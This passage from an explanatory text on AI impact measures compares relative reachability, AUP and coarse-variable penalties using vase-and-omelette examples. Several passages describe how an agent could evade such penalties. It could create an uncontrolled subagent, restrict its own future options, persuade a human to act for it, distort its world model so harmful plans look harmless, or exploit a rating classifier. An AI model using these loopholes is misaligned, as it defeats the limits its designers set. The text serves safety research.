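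Including such effects in the penalty discourages every action. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 for breaking the vase, as in stepwise relative reachability, plus k for every move because of its effect on the weather. The short route has one move and the detour has two, so their total penalties are 0.6 + k and 1.9k. With k = 0.3, the range of λ that solves both the vase and omelette tasks shrinks from 1.5–15 to 2.7–10. At k = 0.54 the range disappears, and the agent either breaks the vase or stands still.

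Better prediction makes this problem worse. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee the change in the weather, so it incurs no penalty for it, while an agent with a powerful physics engine foresees the change and is penalized. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's foresight, because it needs the same foresight to avoid real harm. They add that sensitivity matters most for actions that nearly every task requires, such as moving. If the environment is very sensitive to the firing of a weapon, a large penalty for firing it barely hinders ordinary work.

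Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to describe the world coarsely, with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these facts, because the AI only estimates how its own existence changes their probabilities. If X means that someone switched the AI on and v is a complete list of values for all the variables, one version of their penalty is

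the largest |P(v | X) − P(v | not X)| over all lists v

Using probabilities solves the problem of the voter's breakfast. If Alice's chance of winning is about 50% whatever the voter eats, choosing apricots has almost no predictable impact.

The largest difference can understate how much the AI changes, however. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way without the AI. Every list of values has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that forces one variable to "yes" doubles the probability of half the lists and rules out the others, so the largest difference is still only about one in a million. Half the sum of all the differences would be 0.5, which is a better measure of the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest difference only as an example and allow for softer versions.

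Coarse variables don't remove the chaos either. The air pressure in Dhaka is part of the weather, so a small action can eventually change it. Lindner and colleagues therefore favor comparing probabilities that average over all outside disturbances, though in 2021 they knew of no working method for doing this. They also point out that an advanced AI may improve its predictions by changing its description of the world, in which case the designer no longer controls how coarse that description is.

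Choosing the variables also requires some knowledge of what people value. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means displaced mass, killing everyone is trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel reply that the variables needn't be exactly what people care about. Most people would count the moon's disappearance as a huge impact because of everything else it would disturb, even if they cared nothing for the moon itself. Overestimating an impact also does less harm than underestimating it, since an overestimate mainly makes the agent less useful.

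Chaos most affects measures that compare exact states, because every change in the weather counts as a different state. AUP may be less affected, since two futures with different weather can be equally good for an auxiliary goal. A rule that locks particular features is safer still, provided the weather is not one of them.

### States that the agent can't see or list

Exact relative reachability requires a list of every state, and nearly all the models assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that this limits impact measures to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. Advanced AI agents can work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe, so a regulator couldn't use these measures to decide what such agents may do.

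Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The developer knows the possible actions in advance, and the agent can observe which ones it takes. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, a regulator could allow sequences of T.

This rule does not require observing states, but it addresses a different danger, the unpredictable result of thousands or millions of optimised actions. The agent in the five-state room can break the vase with a single action. Osogami assumes that developers can find and exclude harmful single actions. But whether a step forward is harmful depends on whether a vase is in the way, so the developer cannot exclude only the harmful steps without referring to the state.

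Listing every state may not be necessary, because AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife without such a list. The need to observe what matters is harder to avoid. If the agent in the five-state room could see only its own position, it could not tell A from D or B from C. Walking through the vase to the goal and back would look like returning to the starting state. A penalty on lost reachability would therefore be 0 for any λ, and a constraint that the agent be able to return would allow the trip.

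Naiff and Goel suggest studying agents that must estimate both the baseline and their impact from past observations, using an imperfect model of the world. The model will change as the agent learns, and an idea of impact that fitted the old model may not fit the new one. The agent also has a reason to alter its model so that a harmful plan looks harmless. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is even stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world.

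Armstrong and Levinstein's possible answer is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had the same commitment. They don't find this fully reassuring, because the AI calculates its own penalty, and a careless definition might let it change the result by changing how it processes its inputs. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact once the agent has a model of the world. The designer could do this without changing the model, but Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

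Partial observation is a problem for every model here, but the exact versions of relative reachability and the future-task reward are the furthest from practical use because they also need the list of states.

### The agent's options and other people's

The measures also differ in whose losses they count. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but make no difference to anyone. On this account, a penalty should measure changes in people's attainable utility rather than count changed states.

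AUP measures the agent's own attainable utility, and relative reachability and the future-task reward likewise depend on where the agent can go. Suppose the agent locks a room containing five states and keeps the only key. It can still reach all five states, so the lock adds nothing to its undiscounted reachability penalty, even though no one else can enter. Conversely, a robot that damages its own arm may lose far more options than one that breaks a vase, even if its owner values the vase more.

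The gap widens as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent could always mend the vase perfectly, breaking it would carry no undiscounted penalty, but the owner would have no vase until the agent chose to mend it. Naiff and Goel note more generally that a powerful enough agent can cause great changes and still keep its ability to reach its goals.

A defender of AUP can reply that if the agent gains little power, other people may keep about as much ability to pursue their goals as they would have had without the agent. This is plausible for an agent that might seize money or machines, since people would lose what it took. It is less convincing for the locked room, where the agent can do no more than before. The alternative is to put other people's expected returns directly into the reward, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do, but the agent then has to know what those people want and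 what they can do.

Armstrong (2020) raises a more specific objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. These penalties depend on what the agent itself could do in future, so it can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. It could also create a second agent that it doesn't fully control. The second agent's abilities may not count as the first agent's, in which case the penalty misses them. Naiff and Goel see this as one case of a wider problem, because the agent could instead persuade a human to act for it.

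The objection is much more serious for AUP than for relative reachability. Armstrong concludes that a second agent lets the first become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. AUP penalizes gains to limit the agent's power, so a second agent largely defeats its purpose. Relative reachability still requires the agent to keep its access to many states, even if it creates a second agent. Naiff and Goel add that relative reachability is somewhat weakened indirectly, since the extra power makes it easier to keep options open while changing a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables avoid the loophole, because a change in the Shanghai stock exchange counts no matter who causes it.

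One commenter on Armstrong's post compares the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on the son's age, among many other things, and the commenter expects a robust measure to need similar detail about its environment. Turner replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. SafeLife supports the claim about complexity, but its agents could only move and create or destroy cells, so it didn't test this loophole. Armstrong's examples are small grids that he designed by hand, and they show that the loophole exists but not that a trained agent would find it.

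In a later part of *Reframing Impact*, Turner tried to close the loophole by replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own specified reward and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to pursue it. An agent might deceive a measure of some unrelated goal, but it would have more trouble hiding progress towards its own. Even if this works against a second agent, it gives up the protection of the vase. In a simplified version, the agent pays λ times any increase in the optimal value of the specified reward compared with a no-op. Both ways of reaching the goal in the five-state room raise that value from 9 to 10, though the detour does so one step later:

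short route: 9 − λ

detour: 8.1 − 0.9λ = 0.9 × (9 − λ)

The detour is always worth 0.9 times as much as the short route. The agent therefore breaks the vase when λ is below 9 and does nothing when λ is above 9. Turner's idea also doesn't stop the agent from restricting its own future actions, which was the basis of Armstrong's objection. In the 2022 dissertation that brings together the work on AUP, Turner doesn't claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

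Even without loopholes, a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact, as Armstrong and Levinstein warn. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and say that a proof that no problems remain would be much more valuable.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

Designers want an agent to have little negative impact, but they may welcome a large positive one. Most of the measures don't distinguish between the two. AUP penalizes the agent for mending a vase, as an earlier calculation showed. Relative reachability ignores gains but penalizes every loss, so it would penalize an agent that wiped out a disease for every state containing the disease that the agent could no longer reach.

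Naiff and Goel argue that people with opposite values may still agree about which events are important, even when they disagree about which are good. If one person loves a vase and another hates it, both can agree that breaking it would be a significant change. A cautious designer could give each action the highest impact that anyone assigns to it. Naiff and Goel would then have the agent avoid actions with a high impact and a small or uncertain benefit, such as restraining someone who a model predicts might commit a crime. This rule requires an estimate of the benefit, so the designer must still decide what is good.

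Lindner and colleagues note that a designer could give AUP auxiliary rewards that reflect which side effects are good and bad. But these rewards would have to cover the whole environment, and the designer could get them wrong just as easily as the original reward. This objection applies least to methods that ask people for permission or learn from their feedback, because people tell the agent which changes are acceptable.

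Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the desired result from the penalty, since a designer usually knows that result much better than all the possible harms. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if nobody switches it on. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. The AI may raise the chance of success far above 1 in 1,000, but everything else has to look as it would after a lucky random choice.

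The same approach would help in the room with ten eggs and a vase, where no λ worked because breaking the eggs had a much larger penalty than breaking the vase. If the baseline were a room in which another cook had already made the omelette without touching the vase, breaking the eggs would add no penalty, because they are broken in that room too. Breaking the vase would make one more of the 2,048 states unreachable, and any λ above about 1,843 would deter the agent from doing so. There would be no upper limit on λ, because cooking and walking round the vase would have no penalty.

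This works only if the result could plausibly have come about without the AI. A designer can easily imagine another cook, and a random choice will sometimes pick the best stock. But if the AI's task is something nobody has ever done, the designer may have no believable world to use as the baseline.
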